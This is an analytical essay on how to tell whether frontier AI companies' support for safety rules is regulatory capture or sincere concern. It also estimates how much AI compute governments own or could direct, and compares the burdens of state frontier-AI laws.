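A critic who suspects that a leading AI company shaped a testing law to its own advantage might begin by arguing that the law should cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon. She might then compare the drafts and find that the final text exempts models that a company uses only internally, which favors companies rich enough to keep their best models to themselves. She would also need evidence that the company's lobbyists asked for this exemption, knew what it would do and had the influence to get it. That evidence might come from emails or from testimony by the officials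 who wrote the text.

For frontier AI, even the first step is difficult. Carpenter has suggested in the University of Chicago's online publication ProMarket that the laws Congress has passed can serve as a measure of the public interest. But Congress had passed no law on frontier models by the end of November 2026, so critics have to argue for their own measure. The lack of a law also means that nobody can yet complete the second step at the federal level, so Sacks can at most show that Anthropic is attempting capture there.

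People also disagree about how far policy has to move before it counts as regulatory capture. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* points out that there is no accepted way to measure a regulator's bias, so nobody can say whether one slightly weakened rule or one missed inspection is enough.

Many accusations of capture skip these steps and rely on the fact that a company benefits. Carpenter and Moss call this "deeply insufficient". An industry can benefit from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also serves the industry. Stigler had recommended that economists deduce a law's intended effects from its actual ones. But the economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

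A case from early radio shows how inferring motive can go wrong. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more radio spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from new competitors. Scholars commonly attribute this to the stations' quiet influence, but Moss and a colleague, Jonathan Decker, found essentially no evidence of such influence in the historical record. Moss and Carpenter explain in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, supported the decision because it kept costs down and reception good.

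The political scientist Nolan McCarty has studied very complex industries, where regulators depend on companies for information. Regulators' decisions can then favour the industry even when they are doing their best for the public. Frontier AI is an obvious candidate for this problem, because the companies know far more about their models than any official does.

Statistics, like stories about who benefits, can show that a decision suited an industry without showing why it was made. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, notes that several generations of researchers have found that regulators' decisions partly match what industries wanted. Few could show that the reason was capture rather than, say, an overlap between the industry's interest and the public's.

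It is also not enough to show that a company had a motive. Carpenter and Moss compare an industry with a motive to a son who argued bitterly with his father days before the father was murdered. The police would be right to investigate the son, but a court could not convict him on the argument alone.

Few cases meet the full standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of airline entry probably comes closest in American history, but even there they find the third step hard to prove. They accept that such a strict standard may miss some real capture, but they think observers now see capture where there is none far more often than they overlook it.

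The standard suits historians, who can wait for the archives to open, but legislators who have to decide this year how far to trust Amodei need a way to use weaker evidence.

### How likely is the act under each explanation?

An act is evidence for one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. For each thing a company does, an observer can estimate two probabilities: how likely the company would be to do it if it mainly wanted to hold back rivals, and how likely if it mainly feared AI. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the act favours either explanation. By a standard result in probability, Bayes' theorem,

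odds after the act = odds before × (probability if competitive ÷ probability if danger).

The numbers in this example are invented. An observer starts at even odds between the competitive explanation and the danger explanation. The company then backs a rule that exempts small firms. The observer gives this a probability of 0.3 if the company wants to hold back rivals, because the exemption protects some of the firms it would like to burden, and 0.6 if the company is frightened, because small firms cannot yet build the most dangerous models. The odds are now 1 to 2, so the probability of the competitive explanation falls from 50 to 33 per cent.

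Next, the company backs export controls on chips. A company that wants to hold back rivals would very probably do this, since some of its rivals are Chinese, so the observer puts the probability at 0.9. But a frightened company would probably do it too, to slow down developers whom no American safety rule can reach, and she puts that at 0.8. Multiplying each side gives

0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

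The odds are 0.27 to 0.48, or 36 per cent for the competitive explanation and 64 per cent for the danger explanation.

Nearly all of the change came from the exemption. Support for chip controls fits the competitive explanation very well, but it fits the danger explanation almost as well, so it moved the result by less than three percentage points. The fact that a greedy company would want chip controls is therefore, by itself, almost no evidence that a company supporting them is greedy.

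The answer also depends heavily on the starting odds. Someone who began at 4 to 1 in favour of the competitive explanation would still give it 69 per cent after seeing the same two acts. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) gives a reason to begin with suspicion, arguing that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. This argument applies Stigler's theory to AI. It concerns large companies in general, so it can inform the starting odds before anyone looks at what a particular company has done.

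Moss and Carpenter think companies today probably try to reduce regulation considerably more often than to extend it, particularly since the growth of health, safety and environmental rules. If so, a company that asks for safety rules is doing something profit-seeking companies do not usually do, which is a reason to begin with less suspicion of its motives.

The probabilities can also be disputed. A sceptic might say that a cunning company would support the exemption to disarm its critics, or because the rivals it worries about are too large to qualify. If he raises the 0.3 to 0.5, the final odds become 0.45 to 0.48, almost even. But the two observers now know that they disagree about how cunning companies treat exemptions, and they can look at what dominant companies in other industries have done.

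Observers can also easily count the same evidence several times. If the company backs the same exemption in three different bills, multiplying by the ratio each time would lower the probability of the competitive explanation from 50 per cent to 11. But the company may have made one decision and repeated it, in which case the second and third bills add very little evidence. Leaving acts out can distort the estimate as much, because a critic who counts only the suspicious ones will get a high probability of a competitive motive for any company.

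Accusations of capture deserve the same test. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, and asked interest groups involved in them whether industry had captured the process. Groups working on the same rule disagreed even though she gave them a common definition, and those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say that industry had captured it. People who expect to lose from a rule will often call it capture whether or not it is, so the accusation alone is weak evidence. Andreessen invests in start-ups and Musk owns a competitor of Anthropic, so their evidence matters more than the fact that they complain.

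### Costly signals

A company can easily say that it is frightened of AI whether or not it is, so the statement is almost no evidence of fear. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a company's declarations of good intent cannot by themselves signal it, because a signal must go reliably with good behaviour and anyone can issue a declaration. Observers therefore look for costly signals, which are acts that would not be worthwhile for a company that did not mean what it said.

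The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers an employer who cannot tell before hiring which applicants are productive. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y in money and effort, but costs the more productive ones only half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will not bother with education if

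2 − y* < 1,

and the more productive workers will get it if

2 − y*/2 > 1.

Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. If it is 1.5, a less productive worker who got the education would have 0.5 left after paying for it, so she takes the job that pays 1. A more productive worker would have 1.25 left, so he gets the education. The employer can then tell them apart, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

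The signal works because education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however expensive it was. Similarly, even a billion dollars spent on safety is evidence of a company's motives only if an insincere company would have found the spending less worthwhile.

Delaying a new model can meet this condition. A frightened company and a cynical one might lose the same sales by waiting two months, but the frightened company values the lower chance of disaster, so it will accept some delays that the cynical company would refuse.

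But sacrifices can also improve a person's reputation. Spence notes that education may bring other benefits, such as status, and that these must be added to the wage. Suppose that in his example a diploma brings status worth 0.6. The less productive worker now ends up with 2 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.1 if she studies, which is more than the 1 she gets otherwise. Both groups then get the diploma, so it no longer distinguishes them.

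A company might lose $500 million in sales by holding back a model and gain as much from customers, officials and job applicants who now trust it more. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but published a 244-page account of it, which publicized the model's power even though few people had access. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist of a research group that studies the industry, is quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* as saying that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. If she is right, some of the company's sacrifices were partly advertising.

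Spence assumed that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI companies can build one, because they release models every few months and deal with the same customers and officials each time. Even a cynical company therefore has a reason to keep its promises. The best evidence of sincerity would be a sacrifice that the company did not publicise and that outsiders discovered later, perhaps through a lawsuit, because the company could not have expected credit for it.

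CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied costly signals to AI in 2023 and used the term more broadly, for any statement or act that the sender will pay for if it backs down. It distinguished four kinds:

- A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment, for example to test its models. This costs almost nothing until the company breaks its word, and then only if someone notices and minds.
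- It sinks costs when it pays from the start, for example by building facilities for testing.
- It pays in instalments when the costs come later, as they do if it lets others verify how it uses the chips in its data centres. An insincere company would have to keep paying and would risk exposure the whole time.
- It takes on reducible costs when it may earn the money back. A company that makes its models easier to understand might find that customers prefer them, and then the investment was good business anyway.

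A company that makes no sacrifice may still be sincere. Rosenstock points out that an expensive signal may be incompatible with competitive success.

### What each explanation predicts

After the fact, an observer can make almost any act fit the explanation she favours. She can guard against this by writing down beforehand what she would expect to see under each explanation. Fear of state control of compute sometimes calls for two predictions, because people who fear a foreign government often want different things from people who fear their own.

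| Where to look | Competitive explanation | Danger explanation | State-compute explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for small firms | Narrow or absent if small firms are the feared rivals; harmless if the rivals are large | Broad while small firms cannot build dangerous models, narrower once they can | Broad, because many independent developers make AI harder for a state to control |
| Open-weight models | Restrictions even on weak models, because free models push prices down | Restrictions only on models that are dangerous without their safeguards | Protection for open models if the feared state is one's own; limits on the strongest if it is foreign |
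| Lobbying | Most effort on details that burden rivals; private drafts stricter on them than public statements | Support for rules that bind the company itself; private drafts match public statements | Most effort on chip sales abroad, or on courts and limits for officials at home |
| Unilateral delay | Rare, unless it is cheap or brings good publicity | Some delay when a model seems dangerous, less if a careless rival would take the lead | None if a foreign state is catching up; perhaps a refusal to supply one's own |
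| Limits on government | Little interest, because the government is a customer and a regulator | Safety tests for the government's models too | Strong support, even at the cost of contracts, if the feared state is one's own |
| Export controls | Support if they hold back foreign rivals, opposition if they cost the company sales | Support if they slow unsafe development, doubt if they make a race worse | Strong support if the feared state is foreign; worry about new official powers if it is one's own |

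If a company sells AI models rather than chips, its support for export controls is weak evidence of its motive, since a company with any of the three motives could easily support them. Support for limits on government is better evidence. A company that mainly wants to beat its rivals has little to gain from annoying the government, a large customer that can also regulate it, so a company that supports such limits at real expense probably has some other motive as well.

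An exemption can also be less generous than it looks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) explains that a threshold that covers only frontier models today will cover many more as the frontier moves, and will eventually reach small firms that may be unable to comply. A company that wanted to burden small rivals could therefore support a high threshold and wait. But someone who feared AI might also want the threshold to stay where it is, because a model that can help make a weapon remains dangerous after better models appear. Better evidence of motive is how the company wants lawmakers to update the threshold, and whether its proposals would exempt models that turn out to be harmless.

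Ball's view of open-weight models shows why that row should also be read with care. He accepts that removing their safeguards often takes very little compute, but in 2025 he thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, though he said this could change. A person can therefore take the danger seriously and still oppose restrictions for now. The competitive explanation is best supported when a company tries to restrict open models that take its customers but pose no unusual danger.

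Lobbying is informative about motive because much of it happens in private, where it does little for a company's reputation. The evidence is in the details, as it was with Yandle's bootleggers. If a company praises an exemption in public but leaves it out of the draft it gives to legislators, the draft is better evidence of what the company wants.

### Mixed motives and companies of many people

The ratio method is simplest to apply when only one explanation is true, but a company can easily have several motives. An observer can't tell which motive is decisive from an act that serves all of them. The observer needs cases where the motives conflict, such as when a company would lose its lead by making the safer choice. Such cases are rare because executives naturally prefer policies that are both safe and profitable.

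People in the same company may also support a rule for different reasons. A safety researcher may support it because she is frightened, a finance director because it will slow a competitor, and a lobbyist because no other rule is likely to pass. If the company then backs the rule, its decision may have no single motive. Rosenstock advises observers to ask whether a signal comes from an organisation or an individual developer, and warns that a signal can mislead without anyone intending it to. Hubinger's fear is good evidence of his own motives, but weaker evidence of what motivates Anthropic's lobbyists. A company may also have different motives for backing chip controls and safety tests, so evidence about one policy may not apply to the other.

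### A bad motive and a good rule

Even if someone proved that Anthropic supports testing only to hold back its rivals, it would not follow that testing is a bad idea. Judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for and against it is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

Carpenter and Moss avoid the mistake by distinguishing weak capture from strong capture. Capture is weak if a special interest has made a rule worse but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. It is strong if the public would be better off with no rule at all, or with an entirely new one. Their test is roughly whether

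B − K − C

is above zero, where B is the benefit of the rule, K is its ordinary cost and C is the damage done by capture. Suppose a testing law prevents harm worth 100 and costs 40 to run, and a company has bent it in ways that cost the public another 30. The public still gains 30, so lawmakers should repair the law and keep it. If the company's changes had cost 70, the public would lose 10, and lawmakers should repeal the law or start again. Carpenter and Moss add that a rule written wholly to serve an industry can still leave the public better off.

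The formula also covers well-meant mistakes. If sincere people write a rule, C is zero, but the public still loses if K is larger than B. Coxon's honesty is therefore not an argument for banning work that makes models more capable, just as Anthropic's profits are not an argument against testing them.

Companies can also capture policy by weakening or blocking rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. If investors persuaded Congress to drop a testing law that would have made the public safer, and did so to save their companies money, that would meet all three parts of the standard. Rejecting every rule that some company wants would not keep private interests out of AI policy, because other companies profit when there is no rule.

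## How much compute governments own or can direct

People can fear that a government will control a decisive amount of compute without thinking that any does today, but the fear is more urgent if governments are already close. Chip counts show that governments own a small share of the world's AI compute, and that the share has shrunk. It is harder to estimate how much compute they could direct without owning it, because that depends partly on laws that nobody has yet used for this purpose.

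### Who owns the chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers that started running between 2019 and early 2025. Each system used chips suited to AI, occupied a single campus and had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time. The researchers found candidates through automated web searches, company announcements and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners enter voluntarily, and checked each one by hand.

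A system was classed as private if a company owned it, public if a government body or a university did, and mixed if it had both kinds of owner or if a private project got more than a quarter of its money from a government. Because a private university's machine counts as public, the public share somewhat overstates what governments own.

The public share of computing performance in the dataset fell from about 60 per cent at the start of 2019 to about 15 per cent in March 2025, while the private share rose from less than 40 per cent to about 80. The leading machine in 2019 was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 AI chips. Six years later it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 200,000 much faster chips and cost an estimated $7 billion. The largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22 per cent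 of Colossus's performance. Governments kept building a few research machines, at up to about $600 million each, while companies built dozens to train commercial models and serve millions of users.

Growth rates from Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains the dataset, offer a way to check these shares. The total computing power of public systems grew 1.8 times a year, and that of private systems 2.7 times. In 2019 there were 60 units of public compute for every 40 private ones, a ratio of 1.5. Each year the ratio shrank to 1.8/2.7, or two thirds, of what it had been. After six years it was

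1.5 × (2/3)^6 ≈ 0.13.

That means 13 units of public compute for every 100 private ones, or a public share of about 12 per cent.

The measured share is 15 per cent, and it differs from the calculated share for ordinary reasons. Small errors in the growth rates compound over six years, so if public compute had grown 1.9 times a year instead of 1.8, the calculation would have given about 15 per cent. The calculation also leaves out mixed owners, who had roughly 5 per cent of the performance by 2025. And a rate that summarises the whole period need not fit its first and last years exactly. Since the rates and the shares come from the same data, their agreement shows only that the figures are consistent with each other.

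Whether they are right depends on what the dataset leaves out. The researchers estimate that it covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, and they warn that adding a single system can noticeably change the distribution. But governments are usually more open than companies about the supercomputers they build, so the true public share is probably below 15 per cent. The researchers would also have missed a secret military cluster, but one as large as Colossus would be difficult to hide because it would use as much electricity as 250,000 American households.

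Epoch AI made a newer estimate from chip sales instead of known data centres. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The remaining 29 per cent includes national laboratories, but also xAI, every Chinese buyer, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and businesses that buy their own chips, so governments must own well under 29 per cent. The figures rely on company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports, and they assign some jointly owned data centres to a single company, but these problems are too small to hide a large government share.

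Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. A government that wanted to influence how Anthropic trains its models could therefore pressure Amazon and Google.

### Sovereign AI

Many governments dislike depending on a few American companies and have started paying for compute at home. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for compute that governments outside the United States support in their national interest, and such projects made up around 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025. According to Epoch AI, companies appear to own most of these projects, so governments themselves probably bought a smaller share.

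The South Korean government funded a group of companies and universities to build a national AI model, A.X K1, but SK Telecom, which led the group, bought the chips itself and eventually used 1,536 of them. The project is one of 185 in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, last updated with data to June 2026. A project can qualify without a government owner, but it needs government backing, a link to national strategy and material public investment in compute, models or data.

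Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Ten countries account for about 90 per cent of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two thirds. Some projects elsewhere are tiny by commercial standards. France added 112 AI chips to one of its national supercomputers in 2024, and the University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for a computing centre that it will share with other African universities. The investment totals include both money already spent and money that governments have only promised.

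None of the dozen largest projects on Epoch's list of planned systems has a purely public owner. The list, drawn mostly from announcements in 2024 and 2025, includes a campus in Abu Dhabi that would use 5 gigawatts of power, about 17 times as much as Colossus used in March 2025. Epoch classes its ownership as mixed because the Emirati company G42 is building it and American companies will help operate it. Epoch also classes as mixed a 500-megawatt project of the Saudi company Humain and a French campus due to have about 500,000 chips by 2028. The other plans near the top of the list are private.

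The American and European governments plan to build far larger public systems than before. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips that it is building with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory. The European Union wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and expects companies to pay for part of them. But xAI planned to put 550,000 Blackwell chips in its second Colossus alone. If private compute keeps growing 2.7 times a year, public compute will have to grow faster for governments to regain any of their lost share.

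A government that owns a data centre may still depend on another government. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and about half of all the national infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed American partner. CNAS concludes that a country which builds its own data centre to escape American cloud companies still relies on other American technology. The American government therefore has some power over other states' compute, because it can stop the sale of the next generation of chips.

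### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes rather than a seizure. On that definition, he thinks the nationalisation of AI is already under way. The definition is so broad that most weapons manufacturers would count as nationalised too, but he is right that a government can influence a company by all of these means. The important difference is whether officials can only stop a company from doing something or can also make it use its chips for them.

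Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In 2026, the Pentagon tried to get the company to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The negotiations failed, and on 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. This allowed his department to stop using Claude and to bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

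Anthropic challenged the two decisions in different courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco rejected the first, finding that the law did not permit it. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one.

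The law at issue in San Francisco defines a supply-chain risk as one in which an "adversary" might compromise a national-security system, while the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington majority held that the government did not have to show hostile intent. In the majority's view, the way Anthropic had trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivering it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

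The government's evidence included an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November.

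The Pentagon asked for Claude without Anthropic's two limits but ended up without the model. It never gained the use of Anthropic's weights or of the chips that Amazon and Google rent to the company. Exclusion can still put strong pressure on a supplier that sells to many defence contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that agencies might now treat other American suppliers the same way if the suppliers' restrictions conflict with an agency's needs. These risks give the next company that receives such a demand a good reason to give in quietly.

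Anthropic's refusal is also some evidence that it fears domestic state power. It accepted the loss of military business to keep two limits on what its own government could do with AI, and keeping those limits did nothing to slow a rival.

The dispute led some executives to talk about nationalisation. Altman said he had long thought it might be better if a government built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work, but that this did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory". Alex Karp, head of Palantir, which sells software to the military, predicted that the public would nationalise an industry that took white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Futurism reports both remarks.

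### Stopping a model and commandeering a chip

The licence order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worked much faster than the supply-chain designations. Commerce Secretary Lutnick could decide who used a model, but he had no say over the idle chips, which Anthropic's suppliers could use for other customers or models. Nor could he order a data centre to do a particular job for the state.

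The Defense Production Act lets a US president put government orders ahead of private ones and allocate materials, services and facilities. The Pentagon routinely places priority orders for ordinary military supplies. A company that receives one keeps its property and gets paid, but it can no longer decide which customers to serve first.

The act probably gives the government more power over compute than over models. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can usually turn down a priority order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. Cloud companies already rent out computing time, so a priority order for ten million chip-hours would be for a standard product, while an order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be for something Anthropic has never sold. Amodei said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to use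 the act to force Anthropic to drop its limits. Hegseth chose to exclude the company instead, so no court has decided whether the threat was lawful.

A priority order for a tenth of the compute held by the five largest American owners would give the government the use of about 7 per cent of the world total, roughly half of what all public owners worldwide had in March 2025. Officials would not have to build anything, but some of these chips are abroad, where other governments could object.

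American courts have stopped a president from seizing private industry without authority from Congress. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that he lacked the power to do so. A president who wanted to seize data centres today would face the same obstacle, unless Congress gave him the power or he acted before the courts could stop him.

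Equity stakes have attracted more attention than priority orders but so far give the US government much less control. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat, and promised to vote with the board on most questions. Intel makes chips and does not run large AI data centres, so the stake gives officials no computing time. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares. That would be too little to outvote the other owners, and most of the chips OpenAI uses belong to someone else.

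Kalash thinks a small government stake might suit the companies very well, because a government that owns part of a company may be slower to investigate it or make it pay for harm. He therefore wants a separate public fund to hold any shares, with limited or no voting rights. These conditions would also make it hard for officials to direct the company through its shares.

Senator Sanders's bill would give the government half of each AI company and enough votes to block its decisions. How much compute the government could control would depend largely on how the law defined an AI company. If the definition covered only developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the government would own half of two companies that rent large amounts of compute. If it also covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the government could block decisions about a large share of the world's AI chips.

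### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force". Despite its name, the group is not a military unit, and its work is not confined to superintelligence. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* explains that a few days earlier Trump had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

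*Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, in The News International, noted that Trump did not say what powers the group would have. Its main task is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's proper role. The report is due within 120 days, in February 2027. Under its charter, the group is also meant to identify ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents using existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. In October the group told AI laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

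Members of the group met on 3 December with six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and said they aimed to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* says its job is to coordinate investigations and prosecutions that involve AI and advise on new laws.

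None of this gives anyone the use of any chips, but the group brings together officials who can already hurt a company in other ways, such as by excluding it as a Pentagon supplier or opening a Federal Trade Commission investigation. The phrase "existing authorities" is also broad enough to include the export law that Lutnick used in June and the Defense Production Act. The February report could recommend using these laws more often, and the president could do so without a vote in Congress.

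### Beijing and private Chinese compute

In Epoch's ownership data, "China" means buyers based in mainland China, most of them companies, but estimates of China's compute are often mistaken for estimates of what its government owns. Some of the companies are state-owned, including the telecommunications operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which all run large cloud businesses. Others, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, are private. No reliable public data separates state-owned compute from private compute, partly because Chinese owners stopped submitting their supercomputers to the Top500 list in 2022. Pilz and colleagues suspect that the owners wanted to attract less scrutiny and avoid American sanctions.

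On paper, Beijing can demand a lot from private owners. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and the security services, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property in an emergency if it pays compensation. These laws are broadly worded, and the intelligence law does not mention computing time. Chinese courts, which answer to the Communist Party, would decide whether it covers an order to train a model for the army. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its two cases, but a Chinese company that sued the security services would have little hope of winning.

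Beijing can also get more influence from a small shareholding than Washington has from its stake in Intel. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. Chinese officials have taken similar "golden shares" in other internet companies, mainly to supervise what they publish.

Chinese officials can often direct companies without a law or a shareholding. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. Two months later Reuters reported that data centres with state funding had to use only Chinese chips. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If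 they are accurate, Beijing already decides which AI chips some private companies may buy, and so controls compute more directly than Washington has with American buyers.

This control has practical limits. Ordering the construction of data centres does not guarantee usable compute. Local governments and investors hurried to build AI data centres after 2022, but MIT Technology Review reported that many stood unused by early 2025 because they were in the wrong places or had the wrong equipment. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, where Beijing has power over the companies but not over the hardware. Beijing also wants Alibaba to compete with American companies, and taking a large part of its compute for state projects would leave it with less for that purpose.

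It is therefore reasonable to assume that the Chinese government could use most compute in China in an emergency, but not that it runs that compute now. In March 2025 China hosted about 15 per cent of the computing performance in the dataset, compared with about 75 per cent in the United States.

### Owned, hosted and within reach

Governments own a minority of compute, so the claim that compute is concentrated in governments is false if it refers to ownership. Public owners had about 15 per cent in March 2025, or about 20 per cent with all the mixed systems included. Counting every chip in China as state-owned would raise the total to at most 35 per cent, and the real figure would be lower because this sum counts some Chinese systems twice.

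The total becomes a majority only if it also includes compute owned by private companies in the United States. Compute is concentrated in a few companies, most of them in that country, and the American government has strong but largely untested powers over them. So far it has used those powers to exclude a supplier and to restrict access to two models, but it has not taken over any company's chips. A priority order for computing time looks legally possible, while a general seizure would probably need an act of Congress.

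Governments do not already hold most of the world's AI compute, so anyone who calls for limits on AI for that reason is mistaken. This weakens one version of the state-compute explanation. The fear that a government could take control is better supported, because a government would need the cooperation of only five companies to get most of that compute. All five are American, so the US government is best placed to compel them.

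## Whom the rules burden

The five companies that own most of the world's AI compute can afford to comply with almost any safety rule. If regulation protects the leaders, the companies it harms are likely to be those that can't easily pay for lawyers and auditors. Each rule's thresholds and definitions determine how many of those companies it covers.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, with nearly identical definitions. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a tiny laboratory that Google controlled would qualify.

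California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires little of a frontier developer below its revenue threshold. Such a developer must publish seven items when it releases a model, including the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff who report them.

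A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. It has to summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state every three months about risks from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, but the act sets no such penalty for smaller ones. Amodei's claim that smaller developers are exempt is therefore closer to true for fines than for duties. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size.

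New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law. The act doesn't define the basis for these shares. If officials divide the cost equally, a company with $600 million in revenue will pay as much as Google.

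Most businesses that use AI have no duties under the New York law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The law also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

An earlier version of the New York law was stricter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how lawmakers brought the law closer to California's by replacing a compute test with the revenue test and reducing the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million. California had made a similar cut, from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The switch to revenue helps well-funded laboratories that sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence,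 a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without releasing a product, and it would stay below the revenue threshold however powerful a model it trained.

The fines are small for every company they reach. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of sales at Anthropic's August revenue rate of $65 billion a year, and about 17 hours of sales for a company with annual revenue of $500 million. Relative to revenue, a flat fine is 130 times as large for the smaller company.

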